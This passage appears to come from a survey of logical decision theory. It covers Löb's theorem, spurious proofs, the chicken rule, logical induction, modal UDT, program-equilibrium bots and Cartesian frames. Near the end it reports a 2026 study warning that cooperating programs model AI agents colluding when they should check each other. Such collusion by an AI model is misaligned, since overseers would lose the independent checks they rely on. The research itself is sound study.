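If S proves A() ≠ a, it also proves every conditional that begins with A() = a. If A is an ordinary program that halts, S proves A() ≠ a for every act a that the agent won't take, because a proof can trace A's execution step by step. Nesov (2012) concludes in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* that the most one can hope for is that the agent doesn't find such a proof before it decides.

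An agent that collects all proofs up to the maximum length and picks the highest utility is fairly safe, because a misleadingly low figure for an act can't displace the correct one. But nothing in the code of U determines what the maximum length should be, and if it is too small the agent misses the proofs it needs. An agent without a maximum has to stop at some point, for example when it has found one utility for each act, and it may then stop too early. Nesov gives the example of an agent in NEWCOMB that first finds these two sentences:

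- A() = 1 → U() = 0
- A() = 2 → U() = 1,000

It takes both boxes, which makes both sentences true. Nesov's example assumes a contrived order of proofs, but a theorem of mathematical logic shows that much more natural agents can fail in the same way.

### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic and similar systems can express sentences about their own proofs. Let □X stand for "S proves X". Anyone who trusts S will accept □X → X for every sentence X, since this only says that X is true if S proves it. In 1955, Martin Löb showed that S itself can't do the same, except for sentences that it proves anyway:

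If S proves □X → X, then S proves X.

Slepnev, writing as Cousin it in *AI cooperation in practice*, describes a program to which Löb's theorem applies. The program looks for a proof that it will return 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. Let X be "the program returns 1". From the program's code, S can prove that if X has a proof, the program will find it and return 1. This is □X → X, so by Löb's theorem S proves X. The program therefore finds a proof and returns 1, provided its search is long enough. If it had started with 2, it would have returned 2.

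### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. U returns 5 if A() = 5 and 10 if A() = 10. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider an agent that searches for a proof of a sentence of the form

(A() = 5 → U() = x) ∧ (A() = 10 → U() = y)

in which x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof. But let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0.

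1. Suppose S proves P.
2. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. U returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. "A() = 10" is false, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
5. P is therefore true if S proves it. This reasoning uses only the code of A and U, so S can reproduce it and prove □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, S proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

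S has made no mistake, since P is true. The agent rejects the $10 because of a conditional that is true only because the agent rejects the $10. More computing time doesn't help, because the argument applies to any search that is long enough.

Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that their agent is lopsided, because only a proof in favor of the $5 can change its behavior. A more even-handed agent would search all proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first comparison it finds. Such an agent takes the $10, because the correct comparison follows from U's code in a few lines. But *Embedded Agency* notes that a misleading proof can also be short, and hardly gets longer when U becomes harder to predict.

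In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with discovering the problem. Slepnev's agent receives a proof from a separate program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. By the same use of Löb's theorem, the separate program can find a valid proof that the $5 is the best choice. If U arrives at the 10 only after a long calculation, the correct proof has to include that calculation, which the misleading proof can skip. If the calculation ended in 0 instead, the agent might correctly take the $5 because of the misleading proof.

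Benson-Tilsen (2014) shows in *UDT with Known Search Order* that the choice depends on what S can prove about the order in which the agent searches. His agent can tell whether any given sentence is provable. For each act, it tries the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one for which the conditional is provable. Suppose it tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. If S proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would record 0 for that bill and 5 for the other, and so it wouldn't take the $10. S can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem S proves that the agent won't take the $10, and the agent takes the $5. If the agent tries 10 first for the $10 bill, this argument fails and it takes the $10.

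### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, blocks misleading proofs with a rule that Nesov had suggested. The agent now has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. No computer program can do this. With the oracle, the agent can find out whether S proves a sentence by asking whether a search for the proof would stop. It then follows three steps:

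1. For each act a, check whether S proves A() ≠ a. If it does, do a at once.
2. For each act a, find a utility u such that S proves A() = a → U() = u. If some act has no such u, give up.
3. Do the act with the highest u.

In the first step, called playing chicken with the universe, if the agent finds a proof that it won't take an action, it takes that action. Two lemmas imply that this agent takes one box in NEWCOMB.

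Lemma 1: S proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. Both follow from the code of U, as before.

Lemma 2 is that if S is sound (everything it proves is true), it proves no other utility for either act. Suppose it also proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. U can't return both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove A() ≠ 1. In step 1 the agent would find that S proves this and return 1, so S would have proved a falsehood. (If S also proved A() ≠ 2 and the agent checked that first, it would return 2, which would again make S unsound.) The same argument covers every other utility and the other act.

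A sound S therefore never triggers step 1. Step 2 finds exactly one utility for each act, and in step 3 the agent takes one box.

Only Lemma 2 uses the soundness of S. Slepnev originally wrote that S would otherwise be inconsistent, and changed this to "unsound" after a reader's objection. Soundness is the stronger condition, since a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. S can't prove Lemma 2. If it could, it could also prove that the agent returns 1, and therefore that A() ≠ 2. Step 1 would then make the agent take both boxes. Showing that the agent takes one box therefore requires reasoning about S from outside and assuming that it is sound.

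The rule also solves the five-and-ten problem. S proves A() = 10 → U() = 10 from the code of U. If S also proved A() = 10 → U() = 0, it would prove A() ≠ 10, and the agent would then take the $10. The rule thus guarantees that the agent's logically closed beliefs rule out none of its options, as Levi required of a deliberating agent.

Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and an agent that could rewrite its code might delete the rule. But he proves that something like it is unavoidable for the agents he studies. To guarantee the best act in every problem, an agent must try the highest possible utility first for every act. If S then proved that the agent won't do some act, the agent would record the highest possible utility for that act. It would then choose an act that S had ruled out, so a sound S can't contain such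 a proof. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm also starts with the best outcome, so it has the same protection when an agent applies it to itself.

### Acts with no provable utility

The agent gives up in step 2 if there is an act for which S proves no utility. Soares and Fallenstein mention two situations where this is likely. One is a world with real randomness, such as a version of TANK in which U draws the level by chance instead of returning an average. The other is a world with agents that search for proofs about each other, because Peano arithmetic may be too weak to prove what they will do.

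A reader of Slepnev's post suggested assigning a utility of 0 to any act that S proves nothing about. Slepnev agreed that this would work as an algorithm but was reluctant to call its choices optimal. The 0 is arbitrary, and in TANK, where all the expected utilities are negative, it would make an act with unknown consequences look better than every other act.

*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) points out that step 3 requires the agent to be able to tell which of two utilities is higher. This is possible for whole numbers and fractions, but for real numbers in general, even the oracle can't always tell which is higher.

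### Searching without an oracle

A real program has no oracle and can only examine proofs up to some length, so Nesov adapts the rule. Suppose the correct conditionals have proofs of length at most L. If a misleading conditional about the same act also had a proof of length at most L, the two proofs could be combined into a proof, slightly longer than 2L, that the agent won't do the act. The agent therefore begins by examining all proofs up to that combined length, and immediately does any act that one of them proves it won't do. By the reasoning of Lemma 2, if S is sound, it then has no misleading proof of length L or less, and the agent can safely act on the conditionals it finds.

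But the agent has to know L. In NEWCOMB this is easy because the correct proofs don't depend on A's code. In other problems they might, and that code includes the length of the first search. One of Nesov's readers pointed out that lengthening the search could then increase L, making the search too short again. Nesov replied that L has to be an upper bound that still holds for the longer search.

Another reader suggested using proof length to recognise misleading conditionals directly, by rejecting a conditional if its shortest proof works by refuting the antecedent or proving the consequent. Slepnev objected that one can alter a formal system to make particular proofs longer, and use this to create new traps based on Löb's theorem.

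*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a conditional that seems misleading for a different reason. If the agent does 2, U returns 5. If it does 1, U returns 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent does 1 if Peano arithmetic proves A() = 1 → U() = 10, and otherwise it does 2. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so intuitively act 1 would pay 10. Yet Peano arithmetic proves that it would pay 0:

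1. Suppose A() = 1. Then Peano arithmetic proves A() = 1 → U() = 10.
2. Peano arithmetic can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves A() = 1. It therefore proves U() = 10, and with it its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. In that case U returns 0.

The agent does 2 and receives 5. But Peano arithmetic doesn't prove that the agent won't do 1. If it did, it would also prove A() = 1 → U() = 10 vacuously, and the agent would do 1. The misleading conditional therefore doesn't come from a proof of A() ≠ 1, and playing chicken is designed only to prevent such a proof.

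### Games between unequal players

When two copies of the same program play a game with the same payoffs, each can prove that the other will make the same choice. In the discussion of Slepnev's model, participants rated games between different programs as moderately difficult and games with different payoffs as very difficult.

Being better at prediction can be a disadvantage. In a game of Slepnev's that Soares and Fallenstein describe, a human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9, expecting it to foresee this and write 1. The agent, which can simulate the human, writes 1.

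The same thing happens in a version of NEWCOMB called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor to find out what the opaque box contains. It then takes both boxes regardless, so the predictor has to forecast this, and the agent receives $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Wei Dai describes a related prisoner's dilemma in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, in which one agent must decide within 10^100 steps and the other has vastly more. The faster agent is likely to simulate the slower one while still working out the consequences of its own options.

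Nesov suggests extending the chicken rule to the predictor. The predictor would forecast one box only if it could prove that the agent will take one box. The agent would first search briefly for a proof that the predictor had forecast one box, and would take both boxes if it found one. Such a proof would make a correct predictor wrong, so this first search can't find it. The agent therefore doesn't settle the forecast at this stage, and may still be able to prove that if it takes one box, the predictor forecast one box. Nesov left the formal proof as an open problem. Wei Dai asked how an agent could know which parts of the world to treat this way.

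### Logical omniscience

An agent that believes every logical consequence of its beliefs is called logically omniscient. The oracle gives Slepnev's agent access to everything S proves, so the agent has to prevent S from proving too much. Benson-Tilsen sees this as a reason to study agents that don't have access to all the consequences of their beliefs.

The problem is not limited to agents that search for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which make three assumptions:

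- The agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs by "if A, then B".
- If the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it.
- The agent believes every theorem of the logic.

If the language also allows sentences that refer to themselves, these assumptions imply Löb's theorem, with □X now meaning "the agent believes X". Logics of knowledge add that whatever the agent knows is true (□X → X for every X). By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every sentence, including contradictions. Logics of belief usually add only that the agent doesn't believe a contradiction. This is □X → X where X is a contradiction, so the result is the same. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

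An agent that has ordinary probabilities instead of beliefs is still assumed to be logically omniscient. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If this sentence is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A sentence must be at least as probable as any sentence that implies it, so someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit, even without having calculated it.

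### Prices for unproved sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues drop the requirement that beliefs be logically closed at every moment. A theorem prover slowly produces the theorems of S. Each day, the reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences, including many that the prover has not reached yet. Each probability is the price of a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain when such prices are acceptable. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at each day's prices. It exploits the reasoner if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. "Possible" here refers to every assignment of truth values that is consistent with the theorems produced so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if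 no trader that a computer can run in polynomial time exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every such theorem prover. This one condition implies a long list of properties:

- The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept rising and falling by a substantial amount, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying low and selling high.
- The limits of the prices form a consistent probability distribution, in which every theorem has probability 1.
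- If S neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the limit of its price lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- The reasoner learns patterns that a polynomial-time program can detect, often long before it could prove the sentences concerned. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give "the nth digit of π is a 7" a probability of about 10% for large n.
- The reasoner learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities, and avoids the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

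The reasoner's beliefs thus approach Cn(K) over time. An agent can have a reasonable degree of belief about what U will return even when it can't prove the answer, which helps in worlds where Slepnev's agent gives up.

### What logical induction leaves open for choice

Garrabrant and colleagues list several drawbacks of their algorithm. It uses resources inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on. Its properties hold only in the limit or after a very long time, so an agent that has to choose now has no guarantee about its current probabilities.

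The algorithm also doesn't solve the problem of evaluating acts that the agent won't take. Evaluating them by the probability of U() = u given A() = a, as in Jeffrey's format, again fails for acts that S rules out, because their probability converges to 0. In a probabilistic setting, the agent could try to play chicken by immediately doing any act whose probability is 0, but Benson-Tilsen notes that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to sentences, this may only make the probability infinitesimal.

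If an agent is somewhat uncertain about which act it will choose, its conditional probabilities are defined but not necessarily sensible, as with the agent that associates taking $100 with a cosmic ray. *Embedded Agency* suggests that the agent could instead do every act with some small probability and observe what happens, a method called epsilon-exploration. The agent can learn what the alternatives lead to this way if it faces similar problems many times, but not if it faces a problem only once.

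Even accurate beliefs about conditionals are not enough. In an example from the comments on Slepnev's first post, U returns 1,000 if the agent does 1 and 5 if it does 2. The agent maximises expected utility, and gives a probability of 99% to both of these sentences:

- A() = 1 → U() = 1
- A() = 2 → U() = 5

The agent therefore does 2 and receives 5. The first sentence is vacuously true because the agent does not do 1, and the second is true because U returns 5 when the agent does 2. A trader who had bet against the first sentence, knowing that act 1 would have returned 1,000, would have lost.

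## Decision problems as formulas of provability logic

Proofs about programs that read each other's code are messy because they depend on details such as how long each program searches. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids these details by using provability logic, which leaves out the code and keeps only what is true and what is provable. According to *A primer on provability logic*, Slepnev later proposed rewriting his agent, which uses a halting oracle, in the same logic.

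The language has propositional letters, the usual connectives, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), and the operator □. As before, □X means that a formal system proves X. The system is now Peano arithmetic (PA).

### From programs to equations

In the program version of NEWCOMB, A returns an act and U returns an amount of money. The new format replaces each statement about a returned value with a letter. There are two letters for actions, ONE and BOTH, and four for outcomes. Exactly one letter in each family must be true, and the logic must be able to prove this. The code of U then becomes four equations:

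- $1,001,000 ↔ ⊥
- $1,000,000 ↔ ONE
- $1,000 ↔ BOTH
- $0 ↔ ⊥

The agent is also a family of equations, one per action, each giving the condition under which the agent takes that action. These equations may mention outcomes only inside a □. U can run A to find its action, but if A ran U, U would call A again, and the calls would never end. A therefore has to reason about U by proof.

The format uses only the ranking of the outcomes, so it cannot express probabilities. For TANK, someone would have to calculate the expected cost of each strategy beforehand.

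### GL and its fixed points

The logic is called GL, after Gödel and Löb. It adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem written as an axiom
- If GL proves A, it also proves □A.

GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the letters with sentences of arithmetic. A computer can always check whether GL proves a given formula, though this may take a very long time for long formulas.

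Substituting the problem's equations into the agent's gives circular equations of the form p ↔ F(p). In ordinary logic such an equation may have no solution or several, which is why Poole requires acyclic rules. In GL, if every p in F(p) is inside a □, the provability operator, then there is a sentence H without p such that GL proves H ↔ F(H). All such solutions are provably equivalent. According to the encyclopedia article *Provability Logic*, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved this fixed-point theorem in 1975. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof.

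For example, p ↔ □p has the solution ⊤. The equation p ↔ ¬□p describes Gödel's sentence, which is true if and only if PA doesn't prove it. The solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent.

*Fixed point theorem of provability logic* describes a way to calculate solutions with a truth table that has numbered stages:

- At stage 0, every sentence that begins with □ is true.
- At a later stage, □X is true if X was true at all earlier stages.
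- The other connectives work as usual within each stage.

For p ↔ ¬□p, □p is true at stage 0, so p is false there. This makes □p false at every later stage, so p is true at those stages. The solution ¬□⊥ has the same values, because □⊥ is true only at stage 0. The values stop changing after at most as many stages as the formula has boxes, and the final value is the sentence's actual truth value. The early stages describe situations that aren't real, such as PA being inconsistent at stage 0, but they matter because GL proves a sentence without letters only if it is true at every stage.

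### Modal UDT

The modal UDT agent uses Soares and Fallenstein's search from the best outcome to the worst. For each outcome, it tests the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one for which PA proves "if I take this action, this outcome occurs". If no test succeeds, it takes a default action.

In NEWCOMB, with ONE before BOTH in the order of actions, the truth table is:

| Stage | First test that succeeds | Action | Outcome |
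|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ONE → $1,001,000 | ONE | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | BOTH → $1,001,000 | BOTH | $1,000 |
| 2 and later | ONE → $1,000,000 | ONE | $1,000,000 |

The agent ultimately takes one box and receives $1,000,000. It doesn't take both boxes at stage 0, so the conditional about BOTH is vacuously true there and the test succeeds at stage 1. The agent then takes both boxes at stage 1 and receives only $1,000, which makes the conditional false there and therefore unprovable at all later stages. Stage 1 serves the same purpose as the rule about playing chicken with the universe, which this agent lacks.

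If the problem omits the two impossible outcomes, the agent takes one box at every stage. PA then proves that the agent won't take both, so every conditional about BOTH is vacuously provable. This is harmless because the search has already stopped at the best outcome.

#### A predictor that searches for proofs

Suppose instead that the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if PA proves that the agent will take it alone. The equations now mention the action inside a □:

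- $1,001,000 ↔ BOTH ∧ □ONE
- $1,000,000 ↔ ONE ∧ □ONE
- $1,000 ↔ BOTH ∧ ¬□ONE
- $0 ↔ ONE ∧ ¬□ONE

| Stage | □ONE | First test that succeeds | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | ONE → $1,001,000 | ONE | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | true | BOTH → $1,001,000 | BOTH | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | false | BOTH → $1,001,000 | BOTH | $1,000 |
| 3 | false | ONE → $1,000,000 | ONE | $0 |
| 4 and later | false | none | default | $0 or $1,000 |

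By stage 4, each action has led to two different outcomes, so no conditional is true at every stage and the agent takes its default. If the default is BOTH, it receives $1,000. If the default is ONE, it takes one box and finds it empty, because PA can't prove that the agent takes one box. A program that simply returns ONE receives $1,000,000.

The order of the actions matters too. If the agent tests BOTH before ONE, it takes one box and gets nothing, whatever its default. Such results are easy to get wrong by hand. The researchers who first studied this case believed they had proved a different result on a whiteboard, and found their mistake only after a program that evaluates GL formulas returned a different answer.

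### Fair problems

Comparing decision theories by their winnings requires a rule about which problems count. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 only to agents that follow evidential decision theory. Losing on this problem is no criticism of the other theories, since one can construct a similar problem against any theory. But without a formal definition of fairness, a theory's defenders can dismiss any loss as unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if agents are rewarded and punished only for their actions, and they count Newcomb's problem as fair by this standard.

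Benja Fallenstein gave the idea a formal definition in a series of forum posts in the winter of 2014–15. Let P(a) be the family of outcome formulas when the agent's action formulas are a. The problem is provably extensional if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

In words, two agents that take the same action receive the same outcome, however they choose that action. Every problem whose action letters are all outside the boxes meets this condition, including the first version of NEWCOMB. The version with the proof-searching predictor fails it, because modal UDT with ONE as its default and the program that returns ONE take the same action, but the first receives nothing and the second receives $1,000,000.

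#### The optimality theorem

Kenny Easwaran, Soares and Fallenstein had first proved an optimality result for agents with bounded proof searches. Fallenstein's version for provability logic states that for every provably extensional problem P, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA plus φ, obtains the best outcome that any agent can obtain in P. The proof is short:

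1. Let φ state which outcome each action leads to. Since P is extensional, each action has exactly one.
2. PA plus φ then proves the conditional that connects a best action with the best outcome, so the search stops there at the latest.
3. If an earlier test succeeds, the agent takes that action. PA plus φ proves only truths, so the agent receives the outcome in the conditional, which is at least as good.

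The theorem is stronger than it looks. The sentence φ gives the agent the answer, but Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that general statements about consistency are enough. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. In the truth table, the first n stages don't affect whether a sentence is provable in PA+n. Every sentence without letters settles at some stage, so for each provably extensional problem, a large enough n makes the agent optimal. Whoever writes the problem still has to know how large n must be.

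#### Evil problems

Under this theorem, each problem has a version of modal UDT that is optimal in it, but no version is optimal in all problems. A LessWrong contributor, drnickbone, first made the argument for this limit, and Fallenstein put it into provability logic. For any decision theory T, there is a problem in which an agent chooses between LEFT and RIGHT and receives $5 if it does what T would do in this very problem, and $10 otherwise. This definition is circular, but T's formulas mention outcomes only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem gives a sentence that describes T's action. T receives $5, while an agent that always takes the other action receives $10.

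This "evil" problem is provably extensional, because the sentence about T is a fixed part of the problem and the actual agent's action occurs only outside the boxes. If T is modal UDT, with LEFT ordered before RIGHT, it goes left at stage 0, right at stage 1 and left from then on. Going right would pay $10, but PA can't prove this because the claim is false at stage 1. Modal UDT with PA+2 ignores that stage, goes right and receives $10, although there is a corresponding evil problem for that agent too.

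One reader objected that the winner has only done a longer calculation, and that the loser could do just as well if it knew the result. This explains the theorem about optimality, in which extra axioms supply the missing knowledge, but there is still no single best agent. Randomising doesn't help either, since drnickbone had also described a problem with three or more options in which the reward goes to whichever option T is least likely to take.

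Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the same kind of game, "act differently from Fiona", where Fiona follows their theory. They consider it unfair to her, although it is fair under the formal definition. They would compare Fiona's result with another agent's result in a game about acting differently from that agent, but they know of no principled way to construct such counterparts in general. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) defends a similar construction on the ground that the loser had a better option available. It also considers the reply that agents who know which theory they follow face different problems, and notes that this reply would also disqualify some versions of Newcomb's problem.

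### What would have happened otherwise

The optimality theorem compares an agent with other agents put in its place. *Third-person counterfactuals* proposes asking instead what the same agent would have received for a different action. On this definition, an action leads to an outcome if PA proves that the action implies the outcome and doesn't prove that the agent won't take the action. In its own evil problem, modal UDT would also have received $5 for going right, so it made no mistake.

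If every action leads to some outcome in this sense, modal UDT always takes one of the best actions. Another merit of the definition is that it sometimes gives no answer. For example, if an agent provably always takes its third action, the definition doesn't specify what the other two would have achieved.

But where it does give an answer, the answer can be wrong. Suppose RIGHT pays $5, and LEFT pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent won't go left, in which case LEFT pays nothing. Modal UDT goes left only at stage 0, where every □ is true and LEFT pays nothing, and goes right at all later stages. PA therefore proves that LEFT pays nothing, and the agent takes the $5. Yet PA doesn't prove that the agent won't go left, so an agent that did go left would receive $10. Modal UDT gets this wrong because it evaluates LEFT using only stage 0, where "PA proves that the agent won't go left" holds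 even though it is actually false.

Patrick LaVictoire showed that the theorem has no counterpart for problems that aren't extensional. In the first of his two problems, the agent gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves that it goes left, and in the second, if and only if PA proves that it goes right. Every □ is true at stage 0, so an agent that examines the problem only inside boxes takes the same action at that stage in both problems. If it goes left at stage 0, for example, PA can't prove in the second problem that it goes right. No such agent succeeds in both problems, although for each problem some constant agent succeeds.

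A stronger predictor removes this obstacle. According to a comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, an agent can win both problems against PA+100 by taking one action if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. The post itself concerns a variant that uses a stronger system for each successive search. A predictor can fail to predict this agent even with a stronger system than any the agent uses. In some problems where the predictor succeeds, a constant agent still does better.

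### Cooperation by proof

A program similar to the proof-searching predictor appears in the prisoner's dilemma, where the environment is another agent. Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz had each described a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It never cooperates with a defector, but two CliqueBots written in different programming languages defect against each other.

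FairBot instead cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots each wait for a proof about the other, so mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. Slepnev first showed that they cooperate. Let A mean that the first cooperates and B that the second does. PA can prove each line:

1. □A → B and □B → A, from the two programs' definitions.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
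3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

The derivation does not depend on the two programs being alike. They may even search for proofs in systems that contradict each other, provided both contain a common system strong enough for the argument. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents the pair as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by switching programs. A player who switched to a defecting program would face defection and receive 1 instead of 2.

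FairBot's equation has the same form as that of the proof-searching predictor, and the four outcomes come in the same order. So if modal UDT tests cooperation first, it ends up taking its default action against FairBot. Conversely, FairBot's rule solves the predictor problem. The same five-line derivation shows that an agent that takes one box if and only if PA proves that the box is full receives $1,000,000.

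#### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so it misses the higher payoff it could safely get by defecting. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting such opponents with the example of a cold virus. If you stay at home, you infect nobody, and the virus could mutate and make you sicker but won't. One can describe this as a prisoner's dilemma in which you defect by staying at home and the virus is a CooperateBot, but you have no obligation to help it spread.

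Their PrudentBot cooperates if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and never cooperates with an agent that defects against it. The second condition needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA has no such proof only if it is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency.

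The test against a third party is essential. An agent that considers only the opponent's response to itself can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot once FairBot provably cooperates, so it can't cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

No agent is best against every opponent, since one can build an opponent that cooperates with everyone except one chosen agent. Barasz and colleagues also describe slower variants of FairBot. Every agent of this kind that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the slowest of them. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, because the setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code.

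#### Programs with limited time

GL describes proof searches without a length limit. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded searches. It implies that two FairBots that examine proofs up to length k cooperate if k is large enough. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists the open problem of bounding how much longer the proof of the conclusion can be than the proof of the hypothesis. A good bound would help determine how large k has to be.

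*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to formalise games between such bounded programs. It also settles an open question about the match between CupodBot and DupocBot, which is a bounded FairBot.

Duclaux and colleagues also give each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information about the opponent increased both the cooperation possible in equilibrium and the cooperation that survived when successful programs spread. They regard this as a warning, because their cooperating programs represent AI agents that collude when they are supposed to check each other.

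### Choice as an undecided symbol

In all these formats, the logic supplies theorems and the agent chooses among them. Nesov (2012), in *Consequentialist Formal Systems*, moves the choice into the logic itself. He adds a propositional symbol B about which the axioms say nothing and lets the agent obey it. For NEWCOMB the rules are:

- □B → ONE
- □¬B → BOTH

He then adds an axiom for every sentence S and every possible utility u:

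((□S → U = u) ∧ U ≤ u) → S.

The axiom states that if proving S would bring about the highest possible utility, then S is true. In the first version of NEWCOMB, U is at most 1,000,000, and □B implies ONE and therefore U = 1,000,000. The axiom thus makes B a theorem, and the agent takes one box. The antecedent of each conditional is now the provability of B instead of the act, so a proof that the agent won't take both boxes no longer makes conditionals about that option vacuously true.

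Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the comments that the axioms are inconsistent:

1. Let S be a contradiction C, and let u be a known upper bound on U.
2. If C is not provable, "□C → U = u" is vacuously true, and the axiom yields C. The system therefore proves □C.
3. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the system also proves □S for every S.
4. The axiom for S then reduces to "if U = u, then S". If U has finitely many possible values, one of these values must be the actual one, so the system proves S, whatever S is.

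Nesov accepted the objection. Armstrong suggested replacing the axiom with a one-way rule of inference, and another reader suggested restricting it to symbols without content, such as B. The restriction does not fix a problem that Nesov had noticed himself. Once B is a theorem, U = 1,000,000 follows, which also satisfies the condition in the axiom for ¬B. The system then proves both B and ¬B, and the agent's rules require it to take only one box and also to take both.

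## Cartesian frames: agent and environment without inputs and outputs

Proof-searching agents have trouble because their choice is a fact about a program, and the logic may settle that fact before they choose. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames (2020) start from the agent's freedom to choose and have no input or output channels. What an agent can do or see depends only on how its possible choices combine with the rest of the world.

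### The table of worlds

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame over a set of worlds W as three things:

- a set A of acts available to the agent
- a set E of possible states of the environment
- a function that gives a world a · e for every a in A and every e in E

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the members of A more broadly, as ways the agent can be. A finite frame is a table with a row for each member of A and a column for each member of E. It looks like Savage's table, but its entries are worlds. The same worlds can have several frames, with different boundaries between agent and environment.

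One step of TANK has four worlds, one for each combination of level and valve position. If the agent reads the sensor before it sets the valve, the frame is:

| | Level high | Level low |
|---|---|---|
| Always open | high, open | low, open |
| Always shut | high, shut | low, shut |
| Open only if high | high, open | low, shut |
| Open only if low | high, shut | low, open |

An agent that can't see the level has only the first two rows. The table doesn't mark the last two rows as conditional policies. One could equally treat "match the valve to the level" and "mismatch it" as the basic outputs, and the two constant rows as policies built from them.

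### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines the agent's power over a proposition S, again a set of worlds, by looking at the rows:

- The agent can ensure S if at least one row lies entirely inside S.
- It can prevent S if at least one row lies entirely outside S.
- It can control S if it can both ensure and prevent it.

A proposition that an agent can ensure is close to an act in Jeffrey's sense, which is a proposition the agent can make true. In TANK, the two-row agent can ensure "the valve is open" with its first row and prevent it with its second, so it controls this proposition. It can neither ensure nor prevent "the level is high", because each row contains one world with a high level and one with a low level. The four-row agent also controls MATCH, because its third row satisfies MATCH in both columns and its fourth row satisfies it in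 neither. If the rows are policies and the columns are input sequences, an agent can ensure a formula exactly when the formula is realizable in the sense of reactive synthesis.

An agent that can ensure a proposition can also ensure everything that follows from it. But unlike the logical closure of K, the set of ensurable propositions isn't closed under "and". For example, the agent can ensure "the valve is open" with one row and "the valve is shut" with another, but no row ensures both.

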